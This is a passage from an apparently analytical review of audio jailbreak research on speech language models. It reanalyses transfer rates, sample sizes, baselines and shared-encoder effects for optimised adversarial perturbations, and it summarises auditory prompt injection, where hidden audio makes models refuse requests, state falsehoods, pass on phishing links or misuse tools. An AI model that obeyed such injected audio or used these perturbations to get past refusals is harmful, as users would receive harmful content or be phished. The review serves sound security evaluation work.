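Eight models served as both surrogates and targets: Qwen-Audio (the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio), Qwen2-Audio, Mini-Omni, Mini-Omni2, SALMONN, LLaMA-Omni, BLSP and LLaSM. The two discrete models, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO, were only targets. The published table has figures for 71 of the 72 combinations of surrogate and target, with the cell for audio from BLSP played to SALMONN left blank. This test is still the largest, since the later transfer test by Wang and colleagues covers four models.

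Chen and colleagues removed duplicates from AdvBench and chose 50 harmful requests as representative. They converted these to speech with a synthesizer. For each surrogate, the team optimized a separate recording for every request, then played it ten times to each target. They used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers.

This test gave transfer a better chance than SpeechGuard did. Chen and colleagues ran a fixed number of optimization steps and put no limit on loudness beyond requiring a valid recording, whereas SpeechGuard stopped optimizing at the first harmful answer and made only very faint alterations. Even so, the average single-trial transfer rate was 14%, not much higher than SpeechGuard's 8%. The two studies used different models, requests and judges, so the difference can't be attributed to either change.

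### The transfer rates

The table shows single-trial rates as percentages of the requests that the target refused without an attack. The bold figures are white-box rates, which Chen and colleagues report separately.

| Target | Audio from Qwen-Audio | Mini-Omni | Mini-Omni2 | SALMONN | Qwen2-Audio | LLaMA-Omni | BLSP | LLaSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | **82.5** | 18.8 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
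| Mini-Omni | 17.3 | **40.3** | 20.3 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 15.8 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 11.8 | 22.6 | **48.7** | 3.9 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| SALMONN | 36.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 | **100.0** | 23.3 | 13.3 | not reported | 20.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | **83.6** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 14.3 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 14.3 | **53.6** | 10.7 | 28.6 |
| BLSP | 30.8 | 30.8 | 23.1 | 53.9 | 46.2 | 46.2 | **69.2** | 30.8 |
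| LLaSM | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | **85.8** |
| SpeechGPT | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| ICHIGO | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 25.9 | 18.5 | 37.0 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

The averages below are calculated from these figures and from the matching any-of-ten figures, with every combination weighted equally:

| Way of counting | Average white-box rate (8 models) | Average transfer rate (71 combinations) | Transfer ratio |
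|---|---|---|---|
| Single-trial | 70.5% | 14.1% | 0.20 |
| Any-of-ten | 80.8% | 26.9% | 0.33 |

The median single-trial transfer rate is 12.5%. Of the 71 rates, 27 are below 5%, and only one (SALMONN to BLSP) is above 50%.

Allowing ten attempts doesn't change the rates for BLSP, LLaMA-Omni and ICHIGO, whose answers apparently don't vary. It raises Mini-Omni's rates from 11–20% to 35–58% and SALMONN's from 10–37% to 33–100%. On Qwen2-Audio, the rate stays at or below 4% for every surrogate's audio, even with ten attempts.

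The transfer rate depended less on the surrogate than on the target. Averaged over targets, the single-trial rate ranges from 7% for audio made on BLSP to 17% for audio made on SALMONN. Averaged over surrogates, it ranges from under 1% with Qwen2-Audio as the target to 37% with BLSP as the target. BLSP's average as a surrogate is low partly because it excludes the easiest target, which is BLSP itself. On the eight targets shared by both surrogates, the average is 7% for BLSP and 13% for SALMONN.

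### How many requests are behind each rate?

Chen and colleagues' table does not show how many requests remained for each target after the exclusions, but readers can calculate most of these numbers from the percentages.

For Qwen-Audio as a target, the seven any-of-ten rates are all 12.5%, 37.5% or 62.5%, which are 1/8, 3/8 and 5/8. If eight requests remained, ten attempts at each would make 80, and every single-trial rate should be a whole number of eightieths. All of them are. For example, 18.8% is 15/80, 2.5% is 2/80 and 22.5% is 18/80.

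More generally, a printed percentage $p$ fits a set of $N$ requests if some whole number $k$ satisfies

$$\left|\frac{100\,k}{N} - p\right| \le 0.05,$$

which is the most that rounding to one decimal place can change it. For a single-trial rate, $10N$ replaces $N$. BLSP's rates of 23.1%, 30.8%, 46.2% and 53.9% are 3, 4, 6 and 7 thirteenths. The last is actually 53.846%, so it should have been printed as 53.8%. Someone probably rounded it twice, first to 53.85 and then to 53.9, and the same slip would explain the 4.4% in Mini-Omni2's row.

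These request counts are inferred from the published rates. If $N$ fits, so do $2N$ and $3N$, so the method can only identify the most plausible count. SALMONN's rates fit three requests. They would also fit six, but only if all twelve of its published transfer figures happened to be even counts out of six. The same reasoning favours 23 requests over 46 for Mini-Omni2, though 46 is possible.

Two combinations do not fit, both with audio from Qwen-Audio. Its rates on Mini-Omni2 (11.8% single-trial, 35.9% any-of-ten) match a total of 39 requests. Its rates on SpeechGPT (5.0% and 12.0%) match 50, although SpeechGPT's other rates match 44. A revised version of the paper has the same figures. The team may have applied the wrong list of exclusions, since 39 and 50 are the request counts for LLaSM and Qwen2-Audio.

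Such a mistake could matter for SpeechGPT. If it refused 44 of the 50 unaltered requests, it answered the other six, and the apparent success rate of 12% also amounts to six requests. In that case, all the apparent successes could be requests that SpeechGPT would have answered anyway, and the table doesn't show whether they were.

The white-box rates pass the same check with one exception. LLaSM's any-of-ten rate on its own audio is 97.7%, which matches 42 of 43 requests but no whole number of requests out of 39. The exclusions for LLaSM therefore seem to have differed between the two experiments.

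### Three requests on SALMONN

The table below shows the inferred number of requests for each target and the best any-of-ten result any surrogate achieved on it. The last column gives an exact 95% interval, the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the count.

| Target | Requests refused without an attack (inferred) | Best any-of-ten result | Surrogate | Exact 95% interval |
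|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 3 | 3 of 3 (100%) | Qwen-Audio | 29–100% |
| Qwen-Audio | 8 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | SALMONN | 24–91% |
| BLSP | 13 | 7 of 13 (53.8%) | SALMONN | 25–81% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 23 (or 46) | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | Mini-Omni | 27–69% |
| ICHIGO | 27 | 10 of 27 (37.0%) | LLaMA-Omni | 19–58% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 28 | 8 of 28 (28.6%) | SALMONN, LLaSM | 13–49% |
| LLaSM | 39 | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | Mini-Omni2, SALMONN, LLaMA-Omni | 6–31% |
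| Mini-Omni | 40 | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | Qwen-Audio | 41–73% |
| SpeechGPT | 44 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | SALMONN | 10–35% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 50 | 2 of 50 (4.0%) | Mini-Omni, LLaSM | 0.5–14% |

The calculation is simplest at the extremes. If the true success rate is $r$, the chance that three out of three requests succeed is $r^3$. The lower limit is the value of $r$ that makes this chance 2.5%:

$$r^3 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; r \approx 0.29.$$

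So the 100% transfer from Qwen-Audio to SALMONN is compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. Three surrogates had no successes at all on Qwen2-Audio, and there the upper limit comes from the chance of 50 failures in a row:

$$(1-r)^{50} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; r \approx 0.07.$$

A 0% result from 50 requests is therefore much more informative than a 100% result from three. Mini-Omni's 57.5% is also better evidence of transfer than SALMONN's 100%, because it represents 23 broken requests.

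Counting attempts instead of requests does not solve the problem, because ten plays of one recording are weak evidence of how other requests would fare. Qwen-Audio's recordings succeeded on 11 of 30 attempts on SALMONN, but those attempts covered only three requests. Mini-Omni2's recordings succeeded there on 3 of 30 attempts, spread over two of the three requests, so their transfer rate is 10% if counted by attempt and 67% if counted by request.

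The intervals also somewhat overstate the attack's success, because each is for the best of six to eight results for its target, and the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. They are also calculated as if the 50 requests were a random sample from a larger set, which isn't quite true because the requests were picked by hand.

The small samples seem to have made a difference. When Chen and colleagues repeated the white-box attack on all 520 AdvBench requests, the average single-trial rate hardly changed (70.5% to 71.0%), which supports their claim that the 50 requests are representative. But the rates for SALMONN, Qwen-Audio, BLSP and LLaMA-Omni, which each had 28 requests or fewer in the small set, moved by 9 to 16 points. Mini-Omni2's rate, based on 23 or 46 requests, moved by 6 points, and the other three by 2 to 3. They report no transfer rates for the larger set, where SALMONN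 would presumably have had dozens of refused requests instead of three.

Small targets also raise the overall averages, because each combination counts equally no matter how few requests it contains. Weighting every request equally instead lowers the average transfer rate to about 10.4% single-trial and 20.4% any-of-ten. The white-box averages, weighted the same way, are about 67% and 80%, so the transfer ratios become roughly 0.16 and 0.26.

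Even these ratios compare rates measured on different sets of requests. SALMONN's white-box rate of 100% covers only the three requests it refused, but its transfer rate on Qwen2-Audio covers all 50. The team must therefore have optimized 47 recordings for requests that SALMONN already answered. This does not seem to have hurt transfer, since SALMONN and Qwen-Audio refused the fewest requests but had the two highest average transfer rates as surrogates.

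### The missing baseline

Chen and colleagues did not include an unoptimized baseline in their transfer table. Their exclusion rule partly substitutes for one, and how well it does so depends on the target.

On BLSP, LLaMA-Omni and ICHIGO, the optimized audio does better than the plain recording. If a model always gives the same answer to the same audio, the plain recording of a request it refused once will fail every time, so the baseline success rate for refused requests is zero. Repeated attempts cannot explain these models' average transfer rates of 20% to 37%. It is unknown whether random noise would have done as well as the optimized audio. A fair comparison would need noise as loud as the optimized changes, which had no limit on loudness.

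Adding reverberation without any optimization apparently worked better than transferring optimized audio from other models. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, added one kind of reverberation to spoken requests and tested five open models. For English, the average success rate rose from about 2% to 17.6%, above the average single-trial transfer rate in Chen and colleagues' test. On Qwen2-Audio, it rose from 2% to 23%, while optimized audio from other models succeeded on less than 1% of attempts in Chen and colleagues' test. The two studies may have used different requests and judges, so the comparison is only indicative.

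Repeated attempts are a further problem for targets whose answers vary. The published definition does not specify whether requests were excluded based on one plain playing or ten, and even ten would miss some requests that the target refuses only some of the time. Mini-Omni's average any-of-ten rate is 48%, which could occur with no attack if each remaining request had about a 6% chance of succeeding per attempt. Its single-trial average of 15% is harder to explain this way, because repetition does not raise a single-trial rate.

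For SpeechGPT, transferred audio in this test succeeded on an average of 12% of requests in ten attempts. Random noise in SpeechGuard did better, succeeding on 20% to 22% of recordings in three attempts, though again the requests and judges differ.

A baseline borrowed from another paper would not fix the table, because published baselines for the same model differ widely. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, found that plain recordings of all 520 AdvBench requests succeeded on Qwen2-Audio 0.8% of the time. (This is a different group, led by a different Chen.) Wang and colleagues measured 19% on the same model with other requests and another judge.

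False positives are less of a concern, at least for Qwen2-Audio. The HarmBench classifier flagged as harmful only 16 of the model's 3,500 answers to recordings from all seven surrogates, and none of the 1,500 answers to recordings from three of them. At the 16% false positive rate implied by Gao's labelled answers, it would have flagged about 560 of the 3,500. The classifier is evidently far more accurate on Qwen2-Audio's answers here, which were probably plain refusals, than on the mixed answers in Gao's sample.

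Chen, Kim and colleagues had the same problem when they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It wrongly flagged 2 of 21 harmless answers to full-strength attacks. When they used that error rate to correct the measured success rate of a weakened attack, the corrected rate was negative. A judge's error rate therefore has to be measured on answers like the ones it is judging. Mini-Omni or BLSP may fail in ways other than refusing, such as agreeing and then rambling, so the reassuring result for Qwen2-Audio may not apply to them.

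### Is the attack "generally effective"?

Chen and colleagues describe their attack as "generally effective" against the targets, including the discrete ones, especially when measured by the any-of-ten rate. That measure makes the attack look more effective almost by definition, since an any-of-ten rate can never be lower than the single-trial rate for the same recordings.

Ten of the 71 any-of-ten rates are 50% or higher. Five of these are on SALMONN, where the rates are based on only three requests. Qwen-Audio (eight requests) and BLSP (thirteen) have one each. The other three are on Mini-Omni, the only target with both a high rate and a reasonable number of requests. Of the discrete models, ICHIGO (15% to 37%) fits the description much better than SpeechGPT, where no surrogate exceeded 5% on single attempts.

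"Sometimes effective" would be more accurate, and Chen and colleagues call transfer limited on certain models when they discuss future work. Still, an attacker does not need a high average. An attacker with recordings from several surrogates could try them all, and would break at least as many requests as the best surrogate did alone. On Mini-Omni, that is at least 23 of 40. On Qwen2-Audio, the seven surrogates' successes add up to six, so all seven sets of recordings together, with ten attempts each, broke between two and six of the 50 requests.

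## Does one perturbation reused for every request transfer better?

A universal perturbation is one alteration that an attacker adds unchanged to every spoken request. Researchers have apparently not yet compared universal and request-specific perturbations on the same surrogates and targets, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence is from Wang and colleagues, whose perturbation for Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded on about 70% of requests on two other models, far above the 14% average in the ten-model test. But this perturbation also made the two targets much worse at transcribing ordinary speech, and without a noise control it is hard to say how much of the 70% is due to the optimization.

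### Why reuse might help, and why it might not

To make a universal perturbation, the attacker looks for one change $\delta$ that works well on average over $K$ training requests:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log P_{\text{surrogate}}(y_i \mid x_i+\delta).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the recording and the compliant opening for request $i$. A perturbation made for one recording can exploit quirks of that recording, such as a syllable the surrogate was already close to misrecognizing. Averaging over many recordings makes these quirks useless, so the perturbation may instead exploit a more general weakness that other models might share.

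However, every term in the sum uses the same surrogate model, and the formula doesn't penalize perturbations that depend on that model's peculiarities. A perturbation could therefore work on every recording but fail on other models.

There is good evidence for the first half of this argument. Chen and colleagues optimized universal perturbations on Qwen-Audio, and every version succeeded on at least 73% of requests not used in the optimization. They also optimized audio for a harmless goal, making the model answer ordinary questions with a fixed sentence. Audio optimized on a single question almost never worked on other questions, while audio optimized on several usually did. But their transfer test used request-specific audio, so they did not measure whether universal perturbations transfer better between models.

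*I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) suggests a reason why a reused perturbation might transfer better. Gupta and colleagues optimized audio on SALMONN to make toxic output more likely, without tying it to any request, and then paired it with written requests that the model had refused. The best recordings succeeded on up to 65% of requests of the kind they were optimized for, compared with 8% for random noise. A one-second burst, optimized on four recordings and placed before a fifth, succeeded 28% of the time on average.

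When Gupta and colleagues transcribed the optimized audio with Whisper, it often came out as hostile first-person speech. If a perturbation works because it contains something like words, it might transfer to another speech model that recognizes the same words. They tested only SALMONN and raise this as a question for future work. Their results give some reason for doubt. The quieter perturbations left the transcript unchanged and still succeeded 7% to 40% of the time, so hidden words cannot be the whole explanation.

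### Four models, one perturbation each

Wang and colleagues' method, gradient-ratio masking (GRM), scores each of the spectrogram's 128 frequency bands by its effect on the jailbreak relative to its effect on transcription. It normally perturbs only the highest-scoring bands, in order to break refusals without making the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

A speech synthesizer read out all 520 AdvBench requests. One perturbation per model was learned on 80% of them and tested on the other 104. On the models they were made for, the perturbations succeeded on an average of 88.46% of test requests: 92.31% for both Qwen2-Audio and MERaLiON-2 (a speech model built for Singapore), 87.50% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 81.73% for LLaMA-Omni2.

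Wang and colleagues used all of AdvBench, duplicates included, so some test requests probably closely resemble training requests. All the requests came from the same synthesizer. The results therefore show reuse across similar requests in similar voices, which is easier than reuse across arbitrary speech.

Wang and colleagues applied each perturbation to the other three models, giving twelve combinations. Success fell in most of them, and transcription often got worse too. They conclude that GRM is "largely model-specific", which fits their finding that the highest-scoring bands differ from model to model. Their discussion gives figures for only two of the twelve combinations. The perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni reached 71.15% on LLaMA-Omni2 and 70.19% on MERaLiON.

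This was also a fairly easy kind of transfer. The four models use the same speech encoder and therefore the same spectrogram format, so the team could apparently add the perturbation directly to the target's spectrogram. An attacker with only a loudspeaker or a sound file would first have to turn the altered spectrogram back into sound, which loses some detail.

The attack also used a written prompt telling the model to comply and to begin its answer with the same opening that the optimization aimed for. The prompt is the same for every target, so its effect does not have to transfer. If the plain recordings came with a milder prompt, comparing them with the attack would attribute the prompt's effect to the perturbation. This seems not to have mattered much on Qwen2-Audio, because recordings with random noise did hardly better than plain ones.

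### Is the exception transfer or distortion?

The two rates for Qwen2.5-Omni's perturbation correspond to 74 of the 104 requests on LLaMA-Omni2 and 73 on MERaLiON. These counts may include requests that the target answered without an attack, but such requests cannot explain rates this high. LLaMA-Omni2 answered 27 of the plain recordings and refused 77. Even if all 27 are among the 74 successes, the perturbation succeeded on at least 47 of the 77 requests the model had refused, or 61%. MERaLiON answered only seven plain recordings, so the perturbation succeeded on at least 66 of the 97 it had refused, or 68%.

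Distortion might explain this. Wang and colleagues let the perturbation cover all 128 bands only for Qwen2.5-Omni. They followed *ALMGuard* (2025), a defence that uses a reusable perturbation to strengthen refusals. Narrower perturbations had hardly worked on Qwen2.5-Omni. With three quarters of the bands, the success rate was 25.96%, and only seven more requests succeeded than with plain recordings.

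The usual measure of damage to speech is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Wang and colleagues measured it by asking each model to transcribe 500 clips of ordinary speech. They also tested two kinds of audio edit that use no gradients, one from Best-of-N jailbreaking and the other from Jailbreak-AudioBench, a benchmark with 32 types of edit. They applied one randomly chosen edit per recording.

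| What the model heard | LLaMA-Omni2: success rate | LLaMA-Omni2: word error rate | MERaLiON: success rate | MERaLiON: word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recording | 25.96% | 11.04% | 6.73% | 4.93% |
| One random Best-of-N edit | 68.27% | 74.60% | 50.96% | 54.35% |
| One random Jailbreak-AudioBench edit | 51.92% | 30.81% | 44.23% | 12.61% |
| Perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.15% | 42.96% | 70.19% | 28.96% |
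| Perturbation made for this model | 81.73% | 15.51% | 92.31% | 6.71% |
| Random noise as strong as the Qwen2.5-Omni perturbation | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

On LLaMA-Omni2, a single random edit succeeded on 71 requests, almost as many as the transferred perturbation's 74. That alone makes it risky to describe the 71.15% rate as transfer of a learned weakness. Audio edits seem to break many of these models' refusals without any optimization.

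A robustness test on Qwen2-Audio suggests the same thing. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to recordings that already had a Best-of-N edit, the success rate rose from 48.08% to 56.73%. For recordings with Jailbreak-AudioBench edits, it rose from 49.04% to 62.50%. Noise that has little effect on a clean recording can apparently have a larger effect on one that has already been edited.

The evidence for real transfer is stronger on MERaLiON, where the perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded on 73 requests, 20 more than the Best-of-N edits, while causing about half as many transcription errors. If distortion alone caused these successes, one would expect the more damaging edits to succeed more often. The comparison is rough because the edits change speed, pitch and other features that a spectrogram perturbation does not, and word error rate does not measure such different changes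 on a common scale.

Some of the rise in word error rate to 42.96% and 28.96% could come from the attack carrying over to transcription, rather than from the model misrecognizing the speech. The perturbation pushes the model towards a particular opening, and if the model produces that opening when asked for a transcript, every added word counts as an error. Reading the transcripts would show whether this happened.

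The most useful missing control is random noise of the same strength, spread over all 128 bands and tested on LLaMA-Omni2 and MERaLiON. Wang and colleagues ran a noise control only on Qwen2-Audio, under the same limits as that model's perturbation. If full-band noise reached 60% or 70% on the other two models, distortion would explain most of the exception, whereas rates near those of the plain recordings would mean the optimization was responsible.

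A second control would show whether perturbations covering all the bands transfer well from any surrogate or only from Qwen2.5-Omni. For their analysis of band coverage, Wang and colleagues also trained full-band perturbations on the other three models, and the one for Qwen2-Audio reached 78.85% on that model. The control would test each of these perturbations on the models it wasn't trained on.

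Surrogates can differ in this way even when coverage is the same. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested attacks in both directions between two speech recognizers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. In most configurations, attacks transferred about equally well both ways. In one, though, audio made on wav2vec 2.0 caused 58% as many word errors on HuBERT as on wav2vec 2.0, while audio made on HuBERT caused only 15% as many on wav2vec 2.0 as on HuBERT.

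The judge, Llama Guard 3, adds some uncertainty to all the success rates. Wang and colleagues had three people check 20 of Qwen2-Audio's answers per method. For GRM, the judge counted 18 successes and the people counted 17.3 on average. For the Best-of-N edits, the judge counted 10 and the people 7.7. With only 20 answers per method, this is weak evidence that the judge may overcount successes when the audio is badly damaged. The transferred perturbation is closer to that case than one played to the model it was optimized on.

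### Injected commands

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a different use of universal audio, called auditory prompt injection. An outsider alters a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, so that a model says or does something the outsider chose when an unsuspecting user later gives it the recording. The outsider can't know the user's question in advance, so the audio has to work with many different questions.

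Optimizing audio over many user instructions made it much more effective with new instructions on the same model. On Voxtral-Mini, audio optimized with a single pair of instructions achieved its goal 18% to 65% of the time with new instructions, depending on the goal. Audio optimized over many instructions did so more than 77% of the time. Across thirteen open models attacked this way, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%.

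They report only one test between different models, from Voxtral-Mini to the larger Voxtral-Small. The models share a speech encoder but have different language backbones. Mistral has released the weights of both, but the team accessed Voxtral-Small through Mistral's online service, so this is only loosely a test between open models. They used 50 trials per goal, all of which had already succeeded on their local copy of Voxtral-Mini. They also sent the same audio to the online version of Voxtral-Mini.

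| Goal of the injected audio | Voxtral-Mini, online | Voxtral-Small, online |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the audio is empty or inaudible | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 93% | 65% |
| State false information | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 65% | 41% |
| Average | 72% | 45% |

Every trial had worked on the local Voxtral-Mini, but the average success rate fell to 72% on the online version, which is apparently the same model, perhaps because of random sampling or differences in the online setup. The further drop from 72% to 45% is therefore a better estimate of the effect of changing models. The rate after the change was about 62% of the online Voxtral-Mini rate. Because the team tested only trials that had already worked, the transfer rates look higher than they would for all the audio it made. Chen, Wang and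 colleagues write that generalization across models "remains insufficient", especially between model families.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a jailbreak would transfer. A jailbreak has to overcome refusal training, but any sufficiently harmful answer counts as a success. An injected command often doesn't have to overcome that training, because the output can be harmless in itself, but it may have to make the model produce exact words. The phishing link, which is useless if the address is wrong, transferred worst.

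The goal that transferred best was making the model refuse an ordinary request, the opposite of a jailbreak. A model that cannot make out a damaged recording might well refuse or report that it hears nothing, so the first two goals in the table need the noise control that is also missing for GRM. A persona or a phishing link is much less likely to appear by accident, so the 55% and 14% rates for those goals are clearer evidence that something learned on Voxtral-Mini carried over.

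## Does a shared speech encoder predict which transfers succeed?

The jailbreak tests give little support to the idea that audio attacks transfer better between models that share a speech encoder. In the ten-model test, transferred audio did only about one percentage point better than average when the surrogate and target used the same version of Whisper, and that advantage disappears when one pair of closely related models is excluded. Attacks with other goals transfer well from a speech recognizer to retrained copies of it, but less well between recognizers that only have a similar design. Inherited weights therefore probably matter more than design, although inheriting the encoder alone does not seem to be enough.

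### Why a shared encoder ought to help

Each model has an encoder $E$, an adapter $A$ and a backbone $B$. If two models have exactly the same encoder, a recording $x+\delta$ produces the same vectors $E(x+\delta)$ in both, including any errors the encoder makes.

However, the attacker does not choose $\delta$ for its effect on the encoder alone. The gradient runs back through all three parts of the surrogate:

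$$\nabla_\delta \log P_{\text{surrogate}} = J_E^{\top} J_A^{\top}\, g_B.$$

$J_E$ and $J_A$ measure how the outputs of the encoder and the adapter change with small changes in their inputs. The last term, $g_B$, measures how the log probability of the compliant opening changes with the vectors entering the backbone. Only $J_E$ comes from the shared encoder. The optimization pushes the encoder's output in whatever direction the surrogate's adapter and backbone are sensitive to, and another model's adapter and backbone may be less sensitive to that direction or not sensitive at all.

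Models can also share an encoder to different degrees. If two developers use the same published weights unchanged, their encoders are identical. If either developer trains the encoder further, the weights diverge from that common starting point. Encoders can share only a design and come from separate training runs, as the different sizes of Whisper do.

### Which models share what

The table lists the parts of the models in the ten-model test and in the four-model test of a reused perturbation. Qwen2-Audio was in both tests.

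| Model | Test | Speech encoder | Did the developer train the encoder further? | Language backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | Ten-model | Whisper-small | Apparently not | Qwen2-0.5B |
| Mini-Omni2 | Ten-model | Whisper-small | Apparently not | Qwen2-0.5B |
| BLSP | Ten-model | Whisper-small | No | Llama 2 7B |
| Qwen-Audio | Ten-model | Whisper-large-v2 | Yes | Qwen-7B |
| SALMONN | Ten-model | Whisper-large-v2, plus BEATs | No | Vicuna 13B |
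| LLaSM | Ten-model | Whisper-large-v2 | No | Chinese version of Llama 2 7B |
| LLaMA-Omni | Ten-model | Whisper-large-v3 | No | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Qwen2-Audio | Both | Whisper-large-v3 | Yes | Qwen-7B |
| SpeechGPT | Ten-model (target only) | HuBERT, with clustering | No | LLaMA |
| ICHIGO | Ten-model (target only) | A Whisper encoder adapted to give discrete tokens | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Four-model | Whisper-large-v3 | Yes | Qwen2.5-7B |
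| LLaMA-Omni2 | Four-model | Whisper-large-v3 | No | Qwen2.5-7B |
| MERaLiON-2 | Four-model | Whisper-large-v3 | Yes | Gemma 2 9B |

Chen and colleagues mention Whisper as an example of an encoder but give no versions. Wang and colleagues say that their four models use Whisper-large-v3 but don't say which developers changed its weights. Many of the other entries come from general knowledge of the models and were not checked against each developer's paper, so the grouping is provisional.

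The version numbers matter because Whisper-large-v3 takes a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands as input, while Whisper-small and Whisper-large-v2 take one with 80. Even the two large versions therefore receive different inputs for the same sound.

### Regrouping the ten-model results

Because success in this test depended so heavily on the target, a fair comparison has to subtract each target's own average. If $r_{st}$ is the single-trial transfer rate from surrogate $s$ to target $t$, and $\bar r_t$ is the average over all surrogates whose audio reached that target, then

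$$d_{st} = r_{st} - \bar r_t$$

is positive when a surrogate did better than usual on that target. If a shared encoder helps, $d_{st}$ should be mostly positive for pairs with the same encoder. There are 14 such combinations, counting each direction separately:

| Encoder | Audio from | Played to | Transfer rate | Target's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | Mini-Omni2 | Mini-Omni | 20.3% | 14.7% | +5.6 |
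| Whisper-small | BLSP | Mini-Omni | 11.3% | 14.7% | −3.4 |
| Whisper-small | Mini-Omni | Mini-Omni2 | 22.6% | 8.3% | +14.3 |
| Whisper-small | BLSP | Mini-Omni2 | 2.2% | 8.3% | −6.1 |
| Whisper-small | Mini-Omni | BLSP | 30.8% | 37.4% | −6.6 |
| Whisper-small | Mini-Omni2 | BLSP | 23.1% | 37.4% | −14.3 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | SALMONN | Qwen-Audio | 22.5% | 12.3% | +10.2 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | LLaSM | Qwen-Audio | 17.5% | 12.3% | +5.2 |
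| Whisper-large-v2 | Qwen-Audio | SALMONN | 36.7% | 19.4% | +17.3 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | LLaSM | SALMONN | 20.0% | 19.4% | +0.6 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | Qwen-Audio | LLaSM | 0.3% | 2.0% | −1.7 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | SALMONN | LLaSM | 3.3% | 2.0% | +1.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | LLaMA-Omni | Qwen2-Audio | 0.0% | 0.5% | −0.5 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen2-Audio | LLaMA-Omni | 14.3% | 20.4% | −6.1 |

The differences for the 14 combinations that share an encoder add up to 15.6 points, an average of +1.1. The 41 combinations of these eight models with different encoders average −0.4, which is 1.5 points lower. The shared-encoder average also varies by encoder version. It is +5.5 for Whisper-large-v2, −1.8 for Whisper-small and −3.3 for Whisper-large-v3.

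This small advantage depends on a few results. Without the two combinations of Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2, the average falls to −0.4. Those models share developers and a backbone as well as an encoder, so their success with each other's audio is weak evidence about encoders. If the Mini-Omni pair is kept but SALMONN is excluded as a target, because its rates apparently cover just three requests, the average is −0.2. Weighting every combination by its inferred number of requests gives −0.1.

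Any-of-ten rates look slightly more favorable to the hypothesis. On this measure, same-encoder pairs average 2.5 points above the targets' averages, but the gap drops to 0.2 points without the Mini-Omni pair.

Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Eight models can be divided into two groups of three and one group of two in 280 ways. In 78 of these (28%), the within-group combinations exceed the targets' averages by at least as much, on average, as the real same-encoder combinations do. This conclusion is also somewhat robust to a mistake in the table of parts, since a wrong encoder version would only replace one unremarkable grouping with another.

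A shared encoder looks more predictive when the surrogates are ranked for each target. For five of the eight targets, the most successful surrogate had the same encoder as the target, compared with about two expected by chance. Two of the five are the Mini-Omni models again. For another two, the best surrogate was SALMONN, which also came first or tied for first on BLSP and LLaMA-Omni, whose encoders it does not share. The fifth is Qwen-Audio's audio on SALMONN, with its three requests. There may be a real but modest encoder effect, but these results are too noisy to establish one.

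Transfer rates aren't higher when the encoder weights are identical, either. In eight of the 14 combinations, neither developer seems to have changed the encoder, and these average 1.1 points below the targets' averages. The six in which one developer trained the encoder further average 4.1 points above. One would expect the opposite, but the difference is probably due to chance, since it comes almost entirely from Qwen-Audio and SALMONN, the two targets with the fewest requests. Without that pair, the remaining four combinations average 0.8 points below the targets' averages.

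### When every model has the same kind of encoder

Transfer rates in *SpeechGuard* averaged only 8%, which shows that a shared encoder does not ensure strong transfer. In Wang and colleagues' test, all four encoders started from Whisper-large-v3, and success still fell in most combinations. Neither study includes a similar model with a different encoder, so neither can measure how much a shared encoder improves transfer.

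Shared encoder origin cannot explain why the perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni was an exception either, because the perturbations that transferred poorly were also tested between models with encoders of the same origin.

Wang and colleagues choose frequency bands by giving each one a score with a jailbreak part and a transcription part. The transcription part is the same for every model, because they always compute it with the standard Whisper-large-v3 on the same spoken requests. They found that the highest-scoring bands still differ from model to model, so the difference must come from the jailbreak part. Models with closely related encoders thus respond to changes in different parts of the spectrum. Some of this could come from the further training of three of the four encoders, and some from the adapters and backbones.

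An appendix check by Wang and colleagues suggests that such scores are sensitive even to small changes in Whisper. They replaced Whisper-large-v3 with Whisper-large-v3-turbo, a faster version with a much smaller decoder (the part that writes the transcript), and selected the bands again. The new bands overlapped with the old ones by 73% for Qwen2-Audio and 64% for MERaLiON, but by only 28% for LLaMA-Omni2. New perturbations confined to these bands succeeded less often on the models used to optimize them, with the rate on LLaMA-Omni2 falling from about 82% to 55%.

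This was not a transfer test, and the smaller decoder may account for much of the change. Still, the result is a reason not to treat two versions of Whisper as interchangeable just because their names are nearly the same.

### Evidence from attacks with other goals

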